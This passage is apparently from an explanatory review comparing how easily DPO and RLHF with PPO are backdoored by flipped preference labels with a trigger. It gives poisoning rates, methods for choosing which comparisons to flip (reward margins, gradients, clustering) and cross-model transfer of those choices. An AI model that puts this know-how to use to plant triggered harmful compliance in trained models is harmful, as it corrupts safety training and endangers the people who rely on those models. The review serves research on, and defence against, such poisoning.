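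| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

At 0.5%, selected flips had a clear effect and random flips had none. Llama 2's average GPT-4 rating with the trigger was 2.26 after random flips and 3.42 after selected ones. The gap between the clean reward model's scores for answers with and without the trigger was 0.08 after random flips and 2.46 after selected ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.46 means that about 92% of people would prefer the answer without the trigger, while a gap of 0.08 is close to an even split. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, about 43 comparisons, had little effect with either kind of flip, so the attack starts to work somewhere between 43 and 212 comparisons.

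A rating of 3.42 is still well short of full compliance. It falls between the ratings for an answer that engages with a harmful request without warnings and one that includes some prohibited content. At a poisoning rate of 4%, selected flips raised the rating to 4.24. The tables report only averages, so they don't show whether the model is mildly harmful on most prompts or fully complies with many and refuses the rest, a difference that would matter a good deal to an attacker.

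The effect of the same 0.5% also varies between models. Between 0.5% and 1%, Mistral's clean-reward score rose from 1.62 to 4.57 and Gemma's from 2.49 to 5.00. Llama 2's score barely changed over that interval, and its large increase came between 1% and 4%. Gemma was also the easiest to corrupt with random flips. At 4%, they raised its score to 5.25, compared with about 3 for the other two models, so choosing which comparisons to flip added little for Gemma.

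Pathmanathan and colleagues write that selected flips at 0.5% achieved a level of poisoning similar to what had previously taken 4% to 5%. Their DPO results support this for Llama 2 when GPT-4 is the judge, with ratings of 3.42 for selected flips at 0.5% and 3.43 for random flips at 4%. When the clean reward model does the scoring, selected flips at 0.5% score somewhat lower than random flips at 4% in Llama 2 (2.46 against 3.02) and only about half as high in Mistral and Gemma. At 1%, selected flips nearly match random flips at 4% in Llama 2 and Gemma, and do much better in Mistral. One percent is therefore a safer figure than 0.5% for what selection can achieve across all three models, and it still requires only about a quarter as many altered records as random flips at 4%.

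The wide margins probably mark pairs in which one answer is plainly harmful and the other plainly safe, so each selected flip gives the model a clear example of the behaviour the attacker wants. Random flips include many pairs whose answers differ little, and some work against the attacker. In Rando and Tramèr's tests, clean reward models disagreed with the human label on about a quarter of the comparisons. If those models were right about safety and the training data are similar, around 50 of 212 random flips would mark the safer answer as preferred. Rando and Tramèr had found no consistent benefit from a similar ranking when attacking the reward-model pipeline, and Pathmanathan and colleagues treat this contrast as a sign that DPO is more vulnerable.

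### How far to trust single figures

The gap between random and selected flips is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of the 200 test prompts. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of at most 2, so the standard error of an average over 200 answers is at most 0.14. With 0.5% of the comparisons flipped, the gap in Llama 2's average GPT-4 rating is 1.16.

Differences between training runs are harder to assess, because the tables give one figure per setting, without error bars. When the share of random flips rose from 4% to 5%, Llama 2's GPT-4 rating fell from 3.43 to 2.93, although the clean reward model scored its answers as more harmful (4.26, up from 3.02). Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the two measures as consistent, which is true of the broad pattern but not of this step. Differences of half a point between neighbouring table cells probably mean little.

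The choice of comparisons to flip can also matter. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in LLaMA-3-8B through supervised fine-tuning, without DPO. When they changed only which examples they poisoned, and not how many, the attack's success rate on unseen prompts ranged from 3% to 80%. A single random draw can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. But an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain Pathmanathan and colleagues' result at 0.5%, since random flips failed in all three models and after every length of training they tested.

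### More epochs and a lower beta

The 0.5% result also depends on how long the developer trains. The next table shows results after two to five epochs for selected flips with a trigger in 0.5% of the comparisons.

| Epochs of DPO | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, clean reward | Mistral, clean reward | Gemma, clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.09 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 1.36 | 3.17 |
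| 4 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.87 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 2.46 | 1.62 | 2.49 |

After two epochs, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers at 2.09 with selected flips, hardly above the 1.99 with random ones. Mistral's clean-reward score was slightly lower with selected flips (0.29) than with random ones (0.35). Stopping there would have left both models nearly intact. Gemma had already reached 2.65, and further training made no lasting difference.

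Longer training also made random flips more effective at a rate of 4%. They raised Llama 2's clean-reward score by 0.41 after two epochs and by 3.02 after five, so a threshold such as 4% or 0.5% is hard to interpret without the number of epochs. At 0.5%, however, random flips still had no effect after five epochs.

Pathmanathan and colleagues varied beta in Llama 2 models with 4% or 5% of the comparisons poisoned, and found more harm at lower values. They attribute this to a lower beta letting the model move further from where it started. The exact solution of the DPO objective is consistent with this, because it divides the reward margin by beta. In the earlier example of 1,000 votes, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the shift in log odds from 21.97 to 4.39.

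The same division applies to honest comparisons, so a developer who raises beta to weaken an attack also weakens the effect of the safety training. The experiments on beta used poisoning rates eight to ten times as high as 0.5%, so they don't show whether a modest increase in beta would remove the partial effect at that rate.

### Other ways to choose the comparisons

Ranking by margin uses one number per comparison. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried ranking by the gradient, which lists how training on a comparison would change each of the model's trainable weights. They trained a DPO model on clean data, averaged the gradients of the comparisons, and ranked each comparison by how far its gradient pointed in the average direction. Full gradients take a lot of space to store, so the team compressed them with random projections, which roughly preserve the angles and lengths that the ranking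 depends on. The compressed gradients worked as well as the full LoRA gradients.

Both versions beat random flips but did worse than the margin ranking. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the margin ranking works better because flipping the pairs with the widest margins creates the largest errors for a model that has learned the clean data.

They then combined the two rankings, taking the 5% of comparisons with the widest margins (about 2,130) and using the gradient to choose which of those to flip. In Mistral after five epochs, this extra step reduced the clean-reward score from 4.57 to 2.82 with 1% of comparisons flipped. At 0.5%, the score fell from 1.62 to 0.55, not far above the 0.14 for random flips, so choosing from the top 5% was evidently not enough to make such a small attack effective. At 4%, the extra step made almost no difference (6.22 without it and 6.20 with it), but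 any two selections of that size from the same pool must share at least three-quarters of their records.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried a third method that varied the selected prompts, because if most of the widest margins concerned one kind of harm, the model might learn to misbehave only on that subject. They grouped the prompts by meaning, using the language model BERT to represent each prompt as a list of numbers, and drew evenly from the groups. The results barely changed. With ten groups and five epochs, Mistral scored 1.73 at 0.5% and 4.35 at 1%, compared with 1.62 and 4.57 for the plain ranking.

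The margin ranking may not be the best way for an attacker to choose comparisons. Muhamed and colleagues argue that scoring examples one at a time misses that two strong examples may teach the model the same thing and two weak ones may complement each other. Their method trains a small model to predict the success of a whole set, then checks the most promising sets by fine-tuning on them. It raised the success rate by 30 percentage points on average over the strongest methods that estimate each example's influence separately. They studied supervised fine-tuning, so the gain may not carry over to DPO. If it does, an attacker could do the same harm with fewer than 212 comparisons, but would need a few hundred training runs instead of one.

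### Selecting with a different model

An attacker may not know which model the developer will train, or may have no access to it. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore checked whether the same comparisons have the widest margins in different models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, but Llama 2's top comparisons had almost no overlap with those of either model.

That is about 47 comparisons out of 212. Two unrelated rankings would share about one, so the Mistral and Gemma rankings are clearly related, but the overlap may be too small for an attack to work. If an attacker used Mistral to choose 212 comparisons for Gemma, only about 47 would be in Gemma's own top 212. Those 47 are about 0.11% of the dataset, and poisoning 0.1% had no effect on Llama 2 or Mistral. The other 165 could still rank highly for Gemma without making the top 0.5%, in which case the attack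 might work better than the overlap suggests.

Pathmanathan and colleagues see the overlap as a possible way to attack closed models using open ones, but an overlap between two lists is only indirect evidence for that. A direct test would be to train Gemma on comparisons selected with Mistral and check whether they do as much harm as those selected with Gemma itself. For Llama 2, the lack of overlap suggests that an attacker would need Llama 2 itself or a very similar model.

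### The preprint and the conference paper

The conference version keeps the main numbers and narrows the title from "LLM alignment" to "DPO", which better describes the experiments. It also adds tests of methods for filtering out poisoned records. It includes the full table comparing random and selected flips only for Llama 2, the model for which the comparison between 0.5% selected and 4% random looks best. The full tables for Mistral and Gemma are in the preprint.

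In the preprint, Pathmanathan and colleagues also say that DPO and PPO hold up about equally well against random flips, but they left this out of the conference version. There, they give the poisoning rate that PPO requires as at least 4% in the abstract, 3% to 4% in the introduction and 4% to 5% in the results. Depending on which figure is used, DPO needs between a sixth and a tenth as much poisoned data.

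### Without a trigger, a quarter of the data

An annotator who cannot edit prompts can flip labels but cannot add a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels in Mistral's training data without a trigger, they had to flip a selected 25% of the comparisons, about 10,600, to do as much harm as flipping 50% at random. Even random flips with a trigger were much more effective than selected flips without one.

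Neither version's abstract includes the 25% figure. It appears in the preprint's conclusion, but only in the body of the conference paper. Summaries that report only the 0.5% leave out that someone who can change only labels needs to alter 50 times as many comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues call 25% impractical in a real project, and recommend that developers protect prompts from tampering or check them for it.

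Flipping a random 50% of the labels makes each label as likely to be wrong as right, so the dataset no longer contains any information about which answers people prefer. Training on it doesn't consistently make a model safer or more harmful than it was before. Selected flips that match this benchmark therefore cancel the safety training, which is a weaker result than reversing it. Selection probably halves the number of flips needed because the comparisons with the widest margins provide much of the training signal about safety. Flipping them removes the clearest safe examples and adds equally clear harmful ones, while the remaining labels include many close calls.

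The gap between the two kinds of attack fits the earlier example of 1,000 votes, in which a trigger kept the honest labels from diluting the flips. An attack with a narrow enough goal can have a similar advantage without a trigger. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, with two epochs of DPO. The paper's main attack makes invisible changes to images and leaves the labels correct, but it also tested swapping the preferred and rejected answers as a baseline. At a swap rate of 2%, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 83.8% of test images and called red traffic lights green in 98.5%. At 5%, it called red cars blue in 64.0%. After training on clean data, these error rates were between 0% and 1%.

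The attack did little damage elsewhere. The poisoned model still recognized Biden in 84.8% of his pictures, compared with 88.5% for the clean model, and named blue cars and green lights correctly more than 90% of the time. A picture of Trump acts as the trigger by itself, since few of the clean comparisons are likely to involve the same question about him.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25% for general harmfulness, because Jian and Yang's attacker adds new comparisons to the dataset instead of altering existing ones, the model handles images as well as text, and success means giving one particular wrong answer. Still, they show that 25% is not a general minimum for flips without a trigger in DPO. Wu and colleagues had found something similar in the reward-model pipeline, where promoting a single answer took 1% of the labels or less. An annotator who wants a single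 wrong answer may face hardly any opposing labels, whereas making a model harmful on every subject requires overcoming most of the dataset.

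## 2024 to 2026: Whether the two methods were compared on equal terms

The claim that attacking DPO takes about a tenth as much poisoned data as attacking PPO combines results from two research groups. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the 0.5% figure for DPO, and Rando and Tramèr measured the 4% to 5% figure for PPO in 2023. The groups used the same data and much the same attack, but their experiments differed in several ways that affect how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

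| | Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anthropic harmless-base, 42,537 comparisons | The same |
| Models | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, about 7B each |
| Trigger | A string at the end of the prompt, usually SUDO | A string at the end of the prompt |
| Choice of comparisons behind the headline figure | Random | Widest implicit-reward margins in a clean DPO model |
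| Length of training | Usually one pass of PPO, after training the reward model | Five epochs of DPO |
| Evaluation | Clean reward model, 224 prompts | Clean reward model and GPT-4, 200 prompts |
| Definition of success | Scores with and without the trigger clearly separate | No fixed threshold; harm similar to that from random flips at 4% to 5% |
| Lowest rate that worked | 5%, or 3% with two passes or a single topic | 0.5% |

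The most important difference is how the attackers chose which comparisons to flip. The 0.5% figure is for selected flips and the 5% figure is for random ones. Random flips at 0.5% had no effect on DPO either, so the tenfold gap could come from selection, the training method, or both.

The two methods also differ in training length. Over five epochs, DPO uses its 212 altered comparisons 1,060 times. One pass of PPO at a 5% poisoning rate includes about 2,130 prompts with the trigger. By that count, the DPO attack used about half as much poison as the PPO attack, rather than a tenth. This count is rough because the reward model had already been trained on the same records, and because Rando and Tramèr found that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of triggered prompts used to train the policy.

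Neither group set a numerical threshold for success, and the choice of threshold can move the required rate by several percentage points. The experiments in *PoisonBench* illustrate this. In one attack on DPO, the researchers tried to make models mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt contained a trigger. For Llama-3-8B, they fitted the share of answers that mentioned Tesla, $f$, to the poisoning rate $r$:

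$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

On this curve, mentions multiply by about 4.2 for each additional percentage point of poisoned data, without a sudden onset. An attacker would need to poison 2.0% of the data to get a mention in 1% of triggered answers, and 4.7% to get one in half of them. These rates don't carry over to flipped labels, because the attack edits the preferred answer rather than flipping the label. But if flips followed a similar curve, any single threshold for them would depend partly on how it was defined.

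### Random flips in both pipelines

Pathmanathan and colleagues report one direct comparison in an appendix to the preprint. They poisoned a random 10% of the preference pairs, trained a reward model for one epoch, and then trained a policy against it with PPO for another. They compared this policy with one trained by DPO for two epochs, to match the total number of epochs. Beta was 0.1 in both. A clean reward model gave the two policies' answers similar scores, and Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random flips.

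They do not name the model in this experiment or state whether the poisoned prompts contained a trigger. The trigger matters because without one, 10% would probably be too little to harm either model much, and two nearly unharmed models would also get similar scores. They probably used one, since they summarize the result by saying that backdoor attacks with random flips poisoned both methods at around 4% to 5%.

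Even with a trigger, a 10% poisoning rate is well above the rate at which the attack begins to work. If the attack began to work at 2% on DPO and 7% on PPO, both would look badly corrupted at 10%. The appendix is therefore good evidence that heavy random poisoning harms both methods, but weak evidence that the harm begins at the same poisoning rate for both.

The main experiments provide some indirect support at lower rates. After two epochs of DPO with random flips, the gap in clean reward model scores between Llama 2's answers with and without the trigger was 0.41 when 4% of the comparisons were poisoned and 2.12 when 5% were. Rando and Tramèr also found that the backdoor appeared in Llama 2 policies between 4% and 5%. These results come from single runs, but both groups used the same model family, data and kind of flip.

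If two epochs of DPO are the fair equivalent of one epoch for each stage of the pipeline, the headline figure for selected flips should also come from two epochs. After two epochs, selected flips in 0.5% of the comparisons had clearly corrupted only Gemma, but selected flips in 1% had done more harm than random flips in 4% in all three models. The clean-reward scores were 1.32 for selected flips and 0.41 for random flips in Llama 2, 3.59 and 1.63 in Mistral, and 5.33 and 4.72 in Gemma. Selection therefore makes flips several times as effective in DPO even with short training. These results don't show whether it would do the same in PPO.

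### Selected flips against the reward-model pipeline

Pathmanathan and colleagues state that selection does not help against PPO, citing Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attack. But the oracle results measure the accuracy of a 7B reward model, not the behavior of a policy trained against it, and in the same study reward-model accuracy was a poor predictor of policy behavior.

Selection helped against the reward model at a poisoning rate of 3%, but not at 0.5%, the rate most relevant to the DPO result. At 4% and above, accuracy was already close to the level expected from a complete reversal, so selection could make little difference.

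The two groups also ranked the comparisons by different scores, one from a clean reward model and the other from a clean DPO model. With exact optimization and equally expressive models, the margins would be identical, so the rankings would match. In practice the rankings may differ a lot, since even two DPO models, Mistral and Gemma, shared only 22% of their top comparisons. A list that works well against DPO could therefore also work against PPO, even though the oracle's list brought little benefit.

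When Wang and colleagues flipped labels to make a policy trained with PPO write longer answers, selecting which labels to flip worked better than flipping them at random. They took these random flips only from comparisons that favoured the shorter answer. The benefit of selection would presumably have looked larger if they had drawn the random flips from the whole dataset.

However, Wang and colleagues discarded the comparisons with large reward margins, which the oracle attack would have chosen first. Their result disproves the broad claim that selection cannot help against PPO, but it does not show whether ranking by margin would let an attacker plant a harmful backdoor with fewer flipped labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues list finding the most influential comparisons for PPO as future work.

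### A direct test in 2026

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested random flips with a trigger in both pipelines. They again used the Anthropic harmless-base data, but with newer models, Llama-3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." They measured success by counting how many of the models' answers to held-out harmful questions complied.

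The result suggests that DPO is easier to corrupt. When the earlier fine-tuning data were clean, DPO made the 1.7B model comply with every triggered request once 2% of the comparisons had flipped labels. In the pipeline with a reward model and PPO, flipping 5% produced no meaningful compliance. PPO used the same poisoned dataset as the reward model, so the policy encountered the trigger during training.

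This is compatible with the similar scores at 10% in Pathmanathan and colleagues' appendix, since both methods may already fail at that rate. It is harder to reconcile with their conclusion that random flips poison both methods at around 4% to 5%. The 2% figure for DPO falls between two rates they tested, 1% and 4%, but PPO's failure at 5% conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's result.

One possible reason is that Rando and Tramèr included poisoned records in the fine-tuning data. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in their fine-tuning set (2%) made models comply with more than 90% of triggered requests before preference training. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought compliance close to zero. The backdoor survived PPO when the attacker also flipped 5% of the comparisons, but neither form of poisoning was enough by itself.

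Poisoned fine-tuning data also made DPO easier to attack. With 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, about 22 examples, flipping 1% or less of the comparisons brought compliance close to 100%. Poisoning the fine-tuning data at least halved the share of comparisons that had to be flipped for DPO, and let an attack on PPO succeed at a rate where it had otherwise failed. The commonly cited 5% for PPO may therefore apply to an attacker who can alter both datasets, and understate how much an attacker limited to the comparisons would have to poison.

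Rando and Tramèr state that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the models or triggers also matter. The trigger may well matter. In *PoisonBench*, poisoning 3% of the data increased how often Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla by about 6 percentage points when the trigger was "What do you think?", but by 97 points when it was SUDO. Those models were trained with DPO, but PPO might also need more examples to learn an inconspicuous sentence than a strange word. Rando and Tramèr found little difference between triggers, but they tested the alternatives only on a reward model.

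Sanderson and colleagues cite Pathmanathan and colleagues as having established that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO. Their own experiment is stronger evidence, because it used the same starting model, data, trigger and random selection for both methods. But its figures for clean fine-tuning data are for the smallest of the four models, and equal training is hard to define when PPO generates new answers while DPO reuses recorded ones. They also left out GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and which they argue is robust to preference poisoning under their assumptions.

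### Comparisons without a separate reward model

Several other studies compare ways of learning from preferences but leave out the reward-model pipeline. *PoisonBench* tested DPO and four alternatives (IPO, rDPO, SimPO and SLiC-HF) with a flip-and-trigger attack on Llama-2-7B. All five train the language model directly on the recorded comparisons. Averaged over attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness, the trigger lowered the relevant score by 30.0 points with DPO, 22.7 with IPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 with the others. The choice of loss therefore made a modest difference, but the experiment provides no evidence about PPO.

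The researchers also chose comparisons differently from Pathmanathan and colleagues. They preferred pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, to make the altered labels less noticeable. Pathmanathan and colleagues chose pairs with wide margins, where a reversed label is more obvious to someone reading both answers. An attacker who wants to avoid detection might therefore need to alter more than 0.5% of the labels.

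In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only chat with a model and rate its answers. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one. Most experiments used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. With 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 2,000, a 7B model chose a false claim about an invented animal 51% of the time in multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Adding the target question to the coin-flip prompt raised the rate to 65%.

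Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but their numbers do not support that. They report 11% for multiple-choice questions "relative to model prior to any fine tuning" and 5% for open-ended ones. Whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the model before fine-tuning, it is far below 51%. The experiment shows that a model can learn some false information from ratings through DPO, but also that DPO is not always the easier method to poison. Neither DPO nor KTO uses a separate reward model, so the experiment does not test whether adding one would help.

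In another experiment with KTO, they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Rando and Tramèr had found that the share mattered more in PPO, although they varied the number of training passes and not the amount of clean data. If the number matters more in DPO, a 0.5% threshold measured on 42,537 comparisons would overstate the share needed to poison a larger dataset.

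A higher poisoning rate does not guarantee success with DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested an attack meant to make models express negative opinions of AI when a prompt touched on the subject. After one epoch of DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time in a Pythia model and 7% of the time in a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs. DPO changes the relative probabilities of two recorded answers, so a model can rank the attacker's answer higher and still generate something else. The gap between learning a preference and generating text that reflects it can therefore occur with DPO as well as in the pipeline with a separate reward model.

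Studies of label noise without triggers find similar results for DPO, but they also don't compare it with PPO. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with 10% of the labels flipped won 45.9% of contests against one trained on clean labels, and a model trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. This gradual decline is consistent with the example of 1,000 votes.

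The pattern of the flips also matters here. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports the accuracy with which DPO's implicit reward ranked test pairs after Pythia-2.8B was trained on Anthropic data. Flipping a random 10% of the labels reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%, while flipping 10% according to answer length reduced it to 51.7%. Accuracy was still 57.0% when a random 40% were flipped. Length is an easy pattern for a model to learn, and Wang and colleagues also exploited it in the PPO pipeline, so the greater harm from systematic flips is unlikely to be specific to DPO.

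### One percent with a reward model

Attacks on an explicit reward model do not always require poisoning 4% or 5% of the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, the researchers used no trigger and added comparisons that favoured answers mentioning a particular company, organization or group in a positive or negative way. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 from the discussion site Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%).

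They used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each round, the language model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the answer the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds, mentions had been increasing and at least 10% of the top-ranked answers contained the intended mention. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Positive mentions of four of the six targets appeared in at least 95% of answers after training on the Reddit data with 1% of the comparisons poisoned.

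These results show that a low poisoning rate can be enough when the goal is narrow, but they are not directly comparable to the 0.5% for DPO. The attacker wrote new answers instead of flipping labels, and also poisoned 5.1% of the fine-tuning examples for the Reddit experiment. The poisoned fine-tuning data was important, since the attack succeeded in every case where the fine-tuned model already produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. The researchers infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for things that a clean model mentions fairly often.

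Sanderson and colleagues' results with PPO fit this explanation. A corrupted reward model can give a harmful answer a high score only if the policy generates one, and poisoned fine-tuning data make that more likely. DPO does not need the policy to generate a harmful answer, because the training data already contain one.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments used the same selected flips to train both a DPO model and a reward model for PPO. A fair test would start both methods from the same model, fine-tuned on clean data, and give them the same comparisons and trigger. It would cover poisoning rates from 0.1% to at least 5%, repeat each run several times, and judge all the answers the same way. It would also need to report results throughout training, because the two methods can use different amounts of computation over the same number of epochs.

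The test would need two lists of comparisons to flip, one ranked by a clean DPO model's margins and the other by a clean reward model's. A list made with a DPO model may favour attacks on DPO, so both methods should be tested with each list and with a random selection of the same size. If flipping 1% of the labels corrupted DPO but not PPO, whichever list was used, the difference would lie in the training method. If each method were corrupted mainly by the list made with its own type of model, PPO's apparent robustness would be largely due to attackers having used the wrong ranking. Measuring the reward model's margins before PPO begins would also show whether the attack failed to corrupt the scores or corrupted them without changing the policy.

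## What the reward model, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty might filter out

Sanderson and colleagues' experiment suggests that randomly flipped labels corrupt DPO more easily than the reward-model pipeline, but it doesn't show which part of the pipeline resists them. Researchers have suggested three possible explanations. The reward model may average out a few wrong labels among many right ones. PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy writes, which an attacker who flips labels doesn't control. PPO also measures divergence from the reference model on the policy's own answers, whereas DPO constrains that divergence only through the answers in the dataset.

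In 2023, Rando and Tramèr proposed the explanations based on averaging and sampling, but they did not test either one separately. The argument about divergence comes from theoretical work on DPO that is not about poisoning.

### Averaging out scattered flips

A reward model scores every comparison with the same parameters, so a flipped label on one question competes with correct labels on similar questions. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone flips each label with probability $p$, whatever the comparison contains. The share of labels that favour A becomes

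$$q'=(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q)=p+(1-2p)\,q.$$

As long as the flip rate $p$ is below one half, most labels still favor A if most people do, so the best-fitting reward model ranks the two answers in the same order but with a narrower margin. If 90% of people prefer A, randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels reduces the margin from 2.20 to 2.15, and flipping 30% reduces it to 0.66.

Experiments with real reward models show the same pattern. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing. Their calibration also improved, because the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

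Those percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses is right half the time. The lowest figure, 78.9%, is for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data. If its peak accuracy was 73%, like that of Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model, its accuracy fell to about 58%, and it lost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% of its peak accuracy, but Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

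In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) measured both margins and accuracy, again with Anthropic's data. Randomly flipping 16.3% of the comparisons halved the average margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, while Gemma-2-2B required 32.6%. The formula above predicts halving at 19% for pairs on which 90% of people agree and at 25% for pairs that divide people almost evenly. Gemma's figure is higher than the formula allows, perhaps because training ended before the margins reached their ideal size. Accuracy is much less sensitive than the margin. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice that the margins had shrunk.

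Wu also tested how well the weaker reward models choose answers. Another language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked the best, and a clean reward model scored the pick. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random. Scattered flips therefore made the reward model useless without making it favour bad answers.

Anthropic's labels were noisy even before any attack. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the full dataset are wrong, and Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. 212 scattered flips add little to that much disagreement. Rando and Tramèr hypothesized that a pipeline robust enough to learn from such data would also be robust to poisoning.

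Averaging over many comparisons cancels label errors only when they are unrelated to content, and real errors often depend on it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models memorize the resulting errors. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences significantly harmed the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it, so the other 80% had evidently not cancelled out the errors.

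On prompts with a trigger, every label is flipped, so $p=1$ and the formula gives $q'=1-q$, a complete reversal. Averaging therefore predicts that a reward model will resist scattered flips but not flips tied to a trigger, and Rando and Tramèr's reward model did fail at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Averaging cannot explain why the policy resisted poisoning at rates up to 5%, because the reward model had already stopped filtering out the flipped labels at much lower rates.

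DPO also averages over random flips, because it fits the same loss as the reward model. In *Learning Where It Matters*, randomly flipping 10% of Anthropic's comparisons lowered the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward by 1.0 point, almost the same as the 0.9 points in Wu's experiment. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's accuracy falls rapidly as flips increase, but there the chance of a flip depends on the content of the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about random flips. Researchers have confirmed the averaging effect by deliberately corrupting labels, but they haven't shown that it protects the pipeline more than it protects DPO.

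### How one label affects other answers

Two models trained with the same loss can still generalize differently from the same label. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones on the same comparisons, starting from the same language models. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, $h_{x,y}$, which tends to reflect the answer's meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in the answer.

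To see how this matters, Razin and colleagues held the internal representations fixed and worked out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive factor that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the other answer is closer in meaning to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. A flipped label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so it raises the scores of answers that resemble the bad one, whatever words they use.

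The corresponding expression for the implicit reward sums a term for every pair of tokens, one from each answer. Matching tokens push the reward in the expected direction, but different tokens can push it the other way. Training a model to prefer an answer can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of that answer.

Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, while the implicit models got only about 2% right. The effect was smaller with UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

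| Test comparisons | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Same dataset, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The explicit reward model might cope better or worse with flipped labels than DPO. It generalizes better from the correct comparisons in the dataset, but the same ability should also help it learn from the attacker's comparisons. Someone planting a backdoor wants harmful answers in any wording, and a model that generalizes by meaning is better suited to that than one that depends on particular tokens. Razin and colleagues analyzed the wording of answers, whereas the trigger is in the prompt. They also did not study flipped labels, so their work gives a reason to expect a difference between the methods but does not show which would cope better.

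### Answers that the policy has to write first

Rando and Tramèr expected PPO to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning. Their attacker can mislabel answers in the preference data but not the new ones the policy generates during PPO, so even a thoroughly corrupted reward model can't reward a harmful answer until the policy generates one.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the policy starts with a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, and PPO goes once through the 42,537 prompts in the Anthropic data, sampling one answer to each. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 212 prompts contain the trigger, so the policy writes about 4 harmful answers for PPO to reinforce, while DPO trains on all 212 flipped pairs in every epoch. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the policy writes about 43 harmful answers.

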